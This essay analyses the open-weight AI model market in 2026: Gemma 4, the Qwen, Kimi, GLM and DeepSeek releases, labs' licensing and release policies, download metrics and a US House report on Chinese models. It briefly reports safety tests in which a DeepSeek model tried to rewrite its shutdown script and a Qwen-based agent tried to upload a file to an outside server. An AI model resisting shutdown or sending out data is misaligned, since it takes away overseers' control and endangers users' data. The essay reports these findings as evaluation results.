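OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were eight months old when Gemma 4 appeared, but developers were still downloading them in large numbers. Nvidia had been releasing its Nemotron 3 family since December 2025. The smallest, Nano, has about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, so it closely matches Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The 120B Super followed in March. Nvidia can afford to give models away because people need chips to run them. Arcee, a much smaller company, had released Trinity Large, with about 400 billion parameters, in January. All three companies offered an open model several times larger than any Gemma, so an American business that wanted more than 31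 billion parameters could get such a model from any of them but not from Google.

Keeping Muse Spark closed also took away nothing that people were using, because the Llama models stayed available. Meta had already stopped releasing new open models a year before Gemma 4. Developers did lose the prospect of a better Llama, which some had been waiting for.

Gpt-oss and Trinity Large handle only text. Someone who wanted a recent American model that could read images, reason well and fit on one consumer graphics card had few choices besides Gemma 4 until Muse Glimmer arrived, a little over four months after Gemma 4. This helped Google only with customers who ruled out Chinese models, because Alibaba offered the same combination of features throughout that period.

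American companies were weak among the largest open models. Lambert estimated that more than 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of the best Western one in mid-October if Meta and Reflection had not just released theirs. He thought the two releases had cut the gap between American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Google played no part in that change because it still had no open model above 31 billion parameters. Among models of about that size, it was losing ground to other American companies. By December, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion parameters, had also passed Gemma 4 31B.

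## What the Chinese labs released after Gemma 4

Chinese companies still led in open models at the end of 2026, and Gemma 4 had little visible effect on what they released. Alibaba was Google's main Chinese rival in models that run on a single graphics card. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi worked mostly on models far too large for such a card, which compete with Google's Gemini more than with Gemma.

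The labs became less predictable about releasing their models' weights. Alibaba sold its best models only as a service until August, when it released the weights of one. It kept the next one closed in November. In December, DeepSeek published rules that could stop it from releasing a future model's weights.

### Qwen from version 3.5 to 4

On 2 April, the day Gemma 4 came out, Alibaba released Qwen 3.6-Plus without its weights. Alibaba Cloud (2026) said the model would go into the company's own products, including the Qwen app and Wukong, a system of AI agents for businesses. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) counted it among several recent closed models that Alibaba hoped would increase its income from AI.

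Unlike its predecessor, Qwen 3.6-Plus had no open counterpart. Qwen 3.5-Plus, which Willison (2026) covered in February, was a hosted version of the open 397B model, so anyone with enough hardware could run much the same model. Alibaba released open weights for only two smaller 3.6 models, later in April.

The table below draws on Qwen's own release log, which runs to August, and on later announcements.

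| Version | Open weights | Only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, February and March 2026 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | Omni |
| Qwen 3.6, April | 27B, 35B-A3B | Plus, Max-Preview |
| Qwen 3.7, by July | None | Plus, Max |
| Qwen 3.8, from August | 27B, Flash, Flash-Next, 2.4T-A95B (text only) | Max with image and video input |
| Qwen 4, November and December | 35B-A3B | Max |

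The two sizes that Alibaba released with open weights in April are the most direct competitors to Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 31B. Alibaba evidently saw them that way too. noze's *Qwen3.6* reproduces twelve charts in which the Qwen team compared the new 35B-A3B only with those two Gemma models and two of its own older models.

Gemma 4 probably wasn't the reason Alibaba made 35B-A3B, though it may at most have sped up the release. The model came out only two weeks after Google's launch, and Qwen's developers were already planning smaller open versions on launch day. Gemma 4 did give Alibaba a model to compare its own against.

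Alibaba often sells an open model under another name, so lists of its products make the company look more closed than it is. Alibaba Cloud says it also sells Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as "qwen3.6-flash". Epoch AI classes Qwen 3.5 Flash as closed, even though it labels the model as the hosted 35B-A3B.

Qwen 3.7 was closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had withheld the weights of all its top-tier models since late 2025, and Feedbagel's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus combines visual AI with autonomous agent capabilities* reports that it also withheld those of the cheaper Plus. This time Alibaba also released no small open versions. Its log lists no new open model for the sixteen weeks from 22 April to 12 August. This gave companies that had chosen Qwen over Gemma for its frequent updates reason to worry.

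On 12 August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max, the first Max model that anyone could download. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that the open version handles only text, unlike the version Alibaba sells. Its licence requires larger companies to negotiate before they sell access to it, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

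The 27B version came out two days later under Apache 2.0. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reported a third open model, Qwen 3.8-Flash, on 26 August.

Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November but did not release the weights. The model again has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, but only one earlier Max model, Qwen 3.8, had been open, and for only three months.

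Alibaba cut its prices outside China when it switched to a closed model. Qwen 3.8-Max cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. Closing the model benefits Alibaba because no other host can sell the same model for less.

The smaller models stayed open. On 4 December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says that the model already runs in popular programs for home computers, such as Ollama and llama.cpp. The model's context window of more than a million tokens is about four times as long as Gemma 4 31B's.

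Google has faced less new competition on phones and light laptops than on gaming PCs. Alibaba's log lists no new model smaller than 27B between 2 March and late August, so Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B competed mainly with older Qwen 3.5 models.

### The very large open models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, increased the size of its models fastest. It released Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, on 20 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). AI Tech Connect's *Kimi K2.7-Code* describes a version for coding agents, released on 12 June, that also has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

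The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, it is already as compact as a quantized Gemma, but the weights alone would still fill twenty 80 GB chips. The quantized Gemma 4 31B needs about an eightieth as much memory.

Z.ai (Zhipu) kept its models the same size and trained them for longer. GLM-5.1 was available in April and GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, has 753 billion parameters and the same underlying model as GLM-5.2. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) attributes its improvement over GLM-5.2 to further reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks.

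Z.ai built GLM-5.3 for difficult programming, long tasks and defensive security, though the ability to find software flaws would also help attackers. Starting with GLM-5.2, the company and more than a dozen security teams had used its models to search 269 software projects for flaws. Z.ai says they found 2,436, including 1,097 of medium or high severity.

DeepSeek offered V4 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Both were on Arena by mid-June, as was Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which has a trillion parameters. By October the two companies had released newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists both among the models that Moonshot's newest model had overtaken.

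Gemma 4 could hardly have changed the order among models of this size, because Google did not enter one.

### Announcing first and opening later

From July onwards the labs usually offered a new flagship through their own services, or at least announced it, before they published the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Main purpose | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800B | Software engineering, research | 16 July | 27 July |
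| Qwen 3.8-Max | 2,400B, 95B active | Coding, office work, research | 3 August | 12 August |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B | Coding, defensive security | 14 August | 28 August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800B | Coding, 3D design, financial research | 23 October | Promised by 4 November |
| Qwen4-Max | 2,400B | Coding, office work | 16 November | Closed |

The delay was between 9 and 14 days for the four models that the labs opened or promised to open. Moonshot and Z.ai gave reasons for it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the company was working with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source tools so that the model would run properly on release. This should help with the tooling problems that Lambert considers so important. Z.ai said it had added two weeks of safety tests because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

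The delay also helps a lab commercially. During those eleven days in July, anyone who wanted to try Kimi K3 had to use Moonshot's app or pay for its service. The Decoder observed that this turned interest into customers, and suggested that Alibaba announced an open Qwen 3.8 partly to undercut that advantage. Alibaba was selling a preview of Qwen 3.8 at a tenth of the normal price before Moonshot published K3's weights.

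This rivalry explains the summer's releases better than anything Google did. After K3 and Qwen 3.8 came out, someone online asked Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, whether GLM still had a chance following such "epic" upgrades. He replied that his would be "epic plus".

### Why the labs give models away

DeepSeek has given the fullest account of its reasons, in a policy document it published on 3 December. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company says that open weights:

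- speed up academic research and economic innovation
- let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour
- allow users to keep their data under local control
- make the world less dependent on any single system that might fail

These are mostly benefits to other people. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, similarly says that open models reduce costs and remove barriers for developers. These reasons may be sincere, but they don't explain how a company pays to train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

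Local control also helps the labs commercially, because open weights let them reach foreign users who would never send their data to a server in China. The labs earn nothing directly from this use, but some of these users build tools for the models, and others may buy a licence or support.

However, downloading a model does not rule out leaks. Stan reports that in October Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Cohere sells competing models, so it had an interest in publicising the result. Model weights can't send data by themselves, but an agent that uses them can if it has internet access. A company could prevent such uploads by blocking the agent's connections to unknown servers, which is sensible with any model.

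Giving models away also attracts attention, which matters to a young company. Moonshot's annualized revenue had reached $300 million in June, and The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that the company planned to go public in as little as six months. That plan gives Moonshot good reason to want the largest open model in the world.

Low prices used to be part of the same strategy, but prices are now rising. 吕 reports that the average price of a million output tokens from a Chinese model rose from about 12.2 yuan in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. On 13 August DeepSeek announced that the peak-hour price of V4 Pro would rise from 6 to 27 yuan. Kimi K3 costs 100 yuan, or about $15, three to four times as much as the model before it. 吕 concludes that the labs are moving from winning customers to making money from them.

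Open weights make it harder for a lab to sell access to its model, because other hosts can offer the same model for less. A lab that depends more on selling access therefore has a stronger reason to keep its next model closed.

People often suggest a chip shortage as another motive. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and a lab that can't serve every customer loses little by letting others host its model. DeepSeek's peak-hour prices fit this explanation, since a company with plenty of spare chips would have less need to discourage use at busy times. But DeepSeek doesn't mention chips among its reasons. It doesn't mention recruitment either, although a well-known open model probably helps a lab hire researchers, who can see and cite its work.

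There is little evidence that state policy motivated the labs to release open models. Beijing's city government publicised K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), nine days before anyone could download it. This shows that officials were proud of open models, but not that they asked for them. Alibaba's decision to make Qwen4-Max a closed model also suggests that a company can choose not to release its models openly.

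### DeepSeek's conditions for opening a model

DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in its policy but also limited it. A model now needs one approval to go online and a separate one to be released for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The company examines four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each one, it compares the new model with the strongest open models and with a group of leading models, and places it in one of three tiers:

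1. If the model is less dangerous than the strongest open one, DeepSeek may publish the weights.
2. If it matches or exceeds the strongest open model but not the leading group, DeepSeek has to test it without safety filters, prefer safeguards that still work after release, consider releasing it in stages, and get explicit approval from an internal ethics committee.
3. If it reaches the level of the leading group, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis finds a documented margin of safety.

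Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks, tested a version of V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request and published the results in November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them. The tests without filters matter because people who download a model don't get the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers.

The tiers also depend on what other companies do. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at hacking than any open one, which puts it in the second tier. If Moonshot then releases an open model that is even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model drops to the first tier even though it hasn't changed. This makes some sense, because criminals would already have the stronger model. But if several labs followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses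 this by requiring its staff to consider how much a model contributes to the total risk, not only what it adds to the models already available.

The rules restrict DeepSeek most when it is ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek could therefore end up with its best model closed and its next best open, as Alibaba has done with Qwen, though for a different reason.

Two other labs, Z.ai and Moonshot, still open their best models but have put limits on particular ones. Z.ai released *GLM-5.3-Flash* under the plain MIT licence but wrote a new licence for the larger *GLM-5.3*. The new licence requires a security review only for companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model, so it affects almost only giant cloud providers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed training data about hacking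 from Kimi K3.1 Pro before its planned release.

Only Alibaba has clearly closed its models. It also has the least need to win attention, because it has a large cloud business and developers already know its models. If labs close their models for revenue, Moonshot may be next once it has shareholders to satisfy. That is a guess, but Moonshot's first flagship model after a share listing would test it.

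### Whether Google and the Chinese labs want the same users

Gemma competes directly with the Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. They fit on the same graphics cards as Gemma and have the same licence, and Alibaba compares them with Gemma. A translator who wants a private assistant on a gaming PC can try both in an afternoon and keep the one that writes better.

The same translator can't run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. A software company that rents servers can, but it is unlikely to consider Gemma for a programming job that takes several hours. Its realistic alternatives to the large Chinese models are the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google and the Chinese labs therefore compete for some of the same customers, but Google offers them Gemini.

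Price cuts give some support to this. In August OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models by about 80%, and Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price for a limited time. 吕 attributes these cuts mainly to pressure from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. American labs also compete with one another, so they might have cut prices anyway, but a business that can switch to a cheap open model can more easily negotiate a discount.

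Models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash are too large for a home computer but modest for a hosting company. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would need about 160 GB of memory at 4.5 bits each. Someone who uses Gemma 4 through a host could switch to V4 Flash by changing a line or two of code. Gemma 4's limit of 31 billion parameters therefore doesn't protect Google from losing these users to the larger Chinese models.

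An open Google model with several hundred billion parameters would bring Gemma into competition with GLM and DeepSeek. The 124B model that disappeared from Jeff Dean's post would have been too small to do so. Its closest Chinese rival would have been the 122B version of Qwen 3.5, which Alibaba released in February and had not updated by late August.

Moonshot or DeepSeek could also distill its largest model into one that fits on a 24 GB card, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Gemma would then have a second strong Chinese rival on gaming PCs. Gemma would face less competition if Alibaba withheld the weights of its next small Qwen, but the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B in December suggests that Alibaba has no such plan.

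## Which open models developers and companies use

By nearly every public count, developers and companies use Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other open family. Gemma is far behind, but Google's models had more downloads than Meta's in 2026, and Gemma comes closest to Qwen among people who run models on their own computers. Lambert expected ease of use to matter more than test scores, and the figures partly support him, because developers often stay with a model long after better ones come out.

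### What the public counts measure

Downloads are the most quoted figure and the easiest to misread. Lambert and Brand count a download each time a person or program requests a model's files from Hugging Face. A software company that tests its product 100 times a day, each time on a fresh machine that downloads the model again, would account for about 21,000 downloads in seven months, even if it had no customers. By contrast, Airbnb's customer-support assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with customised Qwen models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb might have needed to download each model only once.

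The extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that helps search programs compare pieces of text. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or about 85 a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer report. Its page had only 5,156 likes. That is about 300,000 downloads per like, compared with about 60 for Kimi K3. Software that repeatedly downloads the same small file can explain the difference.

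Lambert and Brand exclude models of this kind and filter sudden spikes out of their older data, so their totals are better evidence about language models. The totals still don't measure what happens after a download, and they leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China.

Derivatives take more effort to make, but some are worth little. Lambert and Brand found a burst of spam derivatives in June 2024, and they exclude copies that only convert a model to run on home computers. The total depends heavily on which models are counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Neither figure includes models that companies fine-tune and keep private.

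Hosting services can measure actual use in tokens, but their counts leave out people who run models such as Gemma on a laptop, and they make models that write longer answers look more popular. If one company ran Artificial Analysis's April tests on Qwen 3.5 27B and another ran them on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen would account for about 72% of the tokens written. Shares also change quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025. By mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

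Mentions in research papers change more slowly and are harder to interpret. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 papers and found Llama still ahead, with Qwen second. Keenable's *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample* (2026) put Qwen first with 29.9% of mentions and Gemma at 13.4%, but that sample contained only 67 mentions for 2026, nine of them of Gemma. The larger tally is more reliable, although a paper can mention Llama without using it.

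### Gemma beside Qwen, Llama and Mistral

Google counted more than 400 million downloads of Gemma, across all generations, by the launch of Gemma 4 in April 2026. In June, Gemma 4 alone was reported to have more than 150 million. These totals are not comparable with Lambert and Brand's 476 million for Llama. By March, they had counted 723 million downloads for all American models, which leaves 247 million for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and all other American developers except Meta. Their total for Gemma must therefore be well below Google's, probably because Google counts more sites and more versions of each model.

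The 150 million figure for Gemma 4 also looks like a broad count. On 23 May, Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each size class. Three older Gemma models made the lists, led by the 1B version of Gemma 3 with 36.5 million downloads, but no Gemma 4 model did. The cutoff for models between 10 and 50 billion parameters was 15.5 million. Gemma 4 had been out for only seven weeks, while its competitors had been available for years, but its absence still makes 150 million downloads on Hugging Face alone by June seem unlikely.

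The table compares companies using the same counter in each column.

| Company | Language-model downloads to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | All downloads on Hugging Face, January to July 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Meta | 476 million (Llama) | 227 million | About 58,000 |
| Google | Under 247 million | 418 million | 82,506 |
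| Mistral | 124 million (to January) | – | – |

The third column comes from CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The last column comes from Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, but Meta's number is calculated from the statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many. In both columns, the figures for Google and Meta cover everything each company has published on Hugging Face, not only Gemma and Llama. Llama models account for about 32,000 of Meta's derivatives.

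Fortune (2026) reported an even larger number for Qwen, 3 billion downloads in six months. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. That description fits better with the 2 billion downloads that Hugging Face recorded in seven months.

Google does best in downloads of GGUF files, a format for running models on ordinary computers. 华尔街见闻 puts Qwen's GGUF downloads at about 39.6 million a month, nearly twice Gemma's and more than five times Llama's, which implies a little over 20 million for Gemma. In total downloads, Qwen leads Google by almost five to one, so Gemma does much better among people who run models at home or on an office laptop, the users Google designed it for.

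The latest figures give no sign that Gemma 4 slowed Qwen down. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, roughly what the same daily rate would produce. Before Gemma 4 came out, Gemma and Llama each accounted for about 10% of new derivatives, more than any other family except Qwen.

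### Comparing models of different sizes

Small models collect far more downloads than large ones, because they are cheap to run and automated tests use them so often. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) allows for this by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = downloads since release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in that size class at the same age

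Qwen 3.5 4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen's RAM score, the ratio of the two, was 4.8. A score below 1 means a model had fewer downloads than the tenth-ranked model at the same age.

American models did surprisingly well by this measure. After 60 days, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.0, ahead of the 122B version of Qwen 3.5 at 6.7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Both American models have about 120 billion parameters, a size Google has never offered in Gemma.

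Later American models of Gemma's size had more trouble attracting users. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which clearly beat Gemma 4 31B in tests, had 1.25 million downloads after nearly four months, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had 2.1 million after two weeks. Good scores evidently don't bring users by themselves. But Qwen's newer models also lead the tests, so its success doesn't prove that habit matters more than scores. Qwen 3.8 27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for Hugging Face.

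### Why developers stay with a model family

Researchers usually want to show that a new training method works better than earlier ones. If the earlier papers used Qwen 2.5, the new paper has to use it too, or readers won't know whether the improvement comes from the method or the model. The new paper then gives the next researcher another reason to use Qwen. According to Interconnects, a whole community was studying reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 when Qwen 3 came out, so upgrading was an easy choice.

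Qwen's range of sizes also adds to its popularity. A student can test an idea with the 0.6B model on an old graphics card, then repeat the test on larger versions if the idea works. In February 2026, six Qwen 3 models between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

Companies also build up work that is tied to one model. A firm that has fine-tuned Qwen to answer customers has training examples in Qwen's format, software settings that suit it and a list of mistakes to watch for. If it switches to Gemma, it can reuse the examples, but it has to repeat the training and check the answers again. A gain of two points on a test may not justify that work.

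Users stay longer with a model when leaving it takes more work. Switching is easy on OpenRouter, where Meta lost nearly all of its share within seven months. Llama lasted much longer among people who had built on it, and it still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, almost a year after Meta's last open release. Across Hugging Face, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 dated from 2022, and none was released in 2026.

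Google therefore had to win over new projects for Gemma 4, since established ones were unlikely to switch models. It also had little time, because interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. By the end of August, Alibaba had renewed interest in its models twice, while Google had added only the 12B model.

### Software support and fine-tuning for Gemma 4

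There is little evidence on whether Gemma 4 avoided the tooling and fine-tuning problems that Lambert saw in earlier versions, but what exists is more encouraging on tooling than on fine-tuning.

Software support for running Gemma 4 seems to have arrived fairly quickly. *Model Intelligence* (2026), an anonymous digest dated 20 June, describes a release of the serving program vLLM that supports the 12B model and Gemma 4's drafters. The 12B, which has an unusual design, came out on 3 June, so its users waited at most two and a half weeks for this release. The large number of GGUF downloads also suggests that Gemma runs acceptably in programs for home computers, although that count includes Gemma 3 and earlier versions.

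Fine-tuning is harder to judge, because the number of derivatives excludes people who tried and gave up. A fair test would be to fine-tune Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B on the same few thousand customer emails, with the same budget for finding good settings, and compare the answers and the hours of work. Without such a test, the most useful evidence is people's accounts of what they had to do to fine-tune a model.

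### An Assamese model built on E2B

Pragyan Phukan, who works in the physics department of Moran College in Assam, in north-eastern India, adapted Gemma 4 E2B to Assamese, a language that barely appears in most models' training data (Phukan, 2026, *AssameseLM-E2B*). He chose E2B because it was small enough to train cheaply and run on ordinary hardware.

Gemma splits Assamese words into too many pieces. In Phukan's example, a 16-word sentence takes 43 tokens. This makes the model slower, since it processes text token by token, and less text fits in its context window. Another problem is that general models asked to write Assamese often drift into the words and grammar of Bengali, which uses nearly the same script and is far more common online.

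Phukan dealt with these problems in four steps:

1. He trained a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on Assamese text with a target of 20,000 tokens. He removed invalid pieces, such as ones that began with a vowel sign that can't start a word, and added the rest to Gemma's vocabulary.
2. He collected Assamese text from about 100 digitised books, news sites, Wikipedia and public web collections, then filtered out duplicates and Bengali.
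3. He trained E2B on this text, which taught it the language but not how to follow requests.
4. He fine-tuned the result on translated instructions and some local ones, to produce a version that answers questions.

The third step ran on a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. Phukan saved memory with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged. For that reason, LoRA alone could not have taught the model what the new tokens meant, so he also trained the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

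Here Phukan ran into the kind of trouble Lambert had described. The standard LoRA library could not work with Gemma 4's own version of a very common type of layer, so he had to replace those layers with ordinary ones before he could start. An experienced programmer can do this in a few lines of code, but a beginner might have given up and tried Qwen. This is only one case, and later versions of the library may have fixed the problem.

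The new vocabulary reduces the example sentence from 43 tokens to 24, a 44% reduction. About 1.8 times as much text of that kind would fit in the same context window. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as nearly 500%, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would leave no tokens.

Phukan reports that the model scored 96.7% overall at answering questions from documents supplied with the prompt, and that it declined every question whose answer was not in the documents. These are his own tests, so they are weaker evidence than an outside evaluation. Still, one person with one graphics card made a usable model for a language that large companies had mostly neglected. Google and Alibaba earn nothing directly from such work, but it gives Assamese developers a reason to start with Gemma next time.

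In the derivative count, Phukan's base model and a careless experiment each add one, provided that somebody downloads them more than five times.

### American companies that chose Chinese models

The best-known commercial case is Composer 2, which Cursor's owner, Anysphere, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Google had no open model of comparable size to offer. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published from January to July 2026 were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular chips, according to 华尔街见闻.

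Airbnb had more models to choose from, because customer support doesn't need one with a trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company used Qwen because it was faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models, according to a post by Lambert that Red Hat (2026) reproduces. Bot Mutiny adds that Airbnb runs the models on US providers' infrastructure and has fine-tuned one to summarise support cases. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

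Cost explains why Airbnb preferred an open model to OpenAI's, but not why it preferred Qwen to Gemma, since both are free to download. The reason may be timing, because Chesky commented before Gemma 4 was released, when Google's alternative was Gemma 3, which had weaker scores and more restrictive terms. Airbnb's choice is therefore poor evidence that companies would reject Gemma 4. If Airbnb stays with Qwen, a likely reason would be the effort of retraining and retesting.

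Many companies sought savings in 2026. A report from the bank UBS, cited by 龙, found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is to keep expensive closed models for hard problems and send routine requests to cheaper ones, including Chinese open models.

### The House committees' case against Chinese models

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026), chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on companies' use of Chinese models. They had opened the investigation in April with letters to companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. The committees found, in agreement with the companies, that firms adopt Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise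 and competitive with leading American systems.

The committees' main argument is a comparison with Huawei. Another House committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. The committees think AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

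They also argue that:

- Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities
- Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese models, which could later become expensive or unavailable
- a model carries its developers' priorities into the companies that use it
- criminals can use powerful open models for cyberattacks

The point about hidden models is strong because a hospital that buys scheduling software may not know that it contains Qwen, and ordinary tests could miss a flaw that appears only in rare situations. The committees recommend an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would be useful regardless of which country the models came from.

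The comparison with Huawei is weaker when it comes to dependence, because a carrier needs the manufacturer for spare parts and updates, while Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen until it found a replacement. The committees do cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The directive is evidence that Beijing wants such models to spread, but not that Beijing made Alibaba or Moonshot AI publish theirs.

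The argument about cyberattacks has little to do with which models American companies should use. The committees describe breaches at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a DeepSeek model, but an attacker could do the same even if no American company had ever used DeepSeek.

The most relevant finding for Google is that the United States lacks a competitive open model at the price and performance buyers want. This was true for work like Cursor's, at least until Meta and Reflection released large models in October. It is less convincing for customer support, where Gemma 4 31B is close to Qwen 3.5 27B and Arena's voters preferred Gemma's answers.

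The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. If he is right, warnings alone will not persuade many firms to switch from Qwen to Gemma. A bill that was advancing in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

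A ban would have more effect, but other developers would benefit along with Google, because a federal contractor with one graphics card could choose Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss-20b or Inkling 2 Mini instead of Gemma 4.

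## Why Google releases some models openly and keeps others closed

Google says it releases Gemma openly because developers asked for open models, customers want control over their own systems, and Gemma complements Gemini. Outsiders add that free models can bring customers to Google's cloud service and phones, which is consistent with what Google sells around Gemma. Google has said less about why it doesn't release Gemma models larger than 31 billion parameters. It may be protecting Gemini's sales, or it may be wary because nobody can recall a model once the weights are public.

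### Google's stated reasons

Google said in its launch post that it chose the Apache 2.0 licence in response to developers' feedback, and it promised users "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". It mentioned on its open-source blog that Gemma helps automate state licensing in Ukraine. A ministry that handles licence applications has good reason to keep them on its own computers.

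Google also wrote there that learning and testing with outsiders had worked better than improving its technology alone. One of its examples is the paper in which its researchers introduced the transformer. Publishing that design also helped a competitor, since OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

These reasons explain why Google releases some models openly, but not why it keeps others closed. A hospital that wants control over a 31B model would presumably want the same control over a 300B model.

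An engineer on the Gemma team, canyon289, came closest to explaining the sizes in a launch-week discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The engineer wrote that the team balances how good it can make a model against how good the model needs to be to excite users. Someone asked whether competition from Llama and Qwen determined that. The engineer replied that Google, as a leader in its field, could "chart our own path". The engineer didn't mention Gemini's sales or safety in either answer, but might not have been free to discuss them in a personal post.

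### How giving away a model can pay

A company can profit from giving one product away if it sells another that people need along with it. Suppose a furniture shop would gain $1,000 a month from a chatbot on its website. The figures here are invented, but the reasoning is standard economics:

1. The chatbot needs a model, at $400 a month, and a rented machine to run it on, at $700. The total is $1,100, so the shop doesn't build it.
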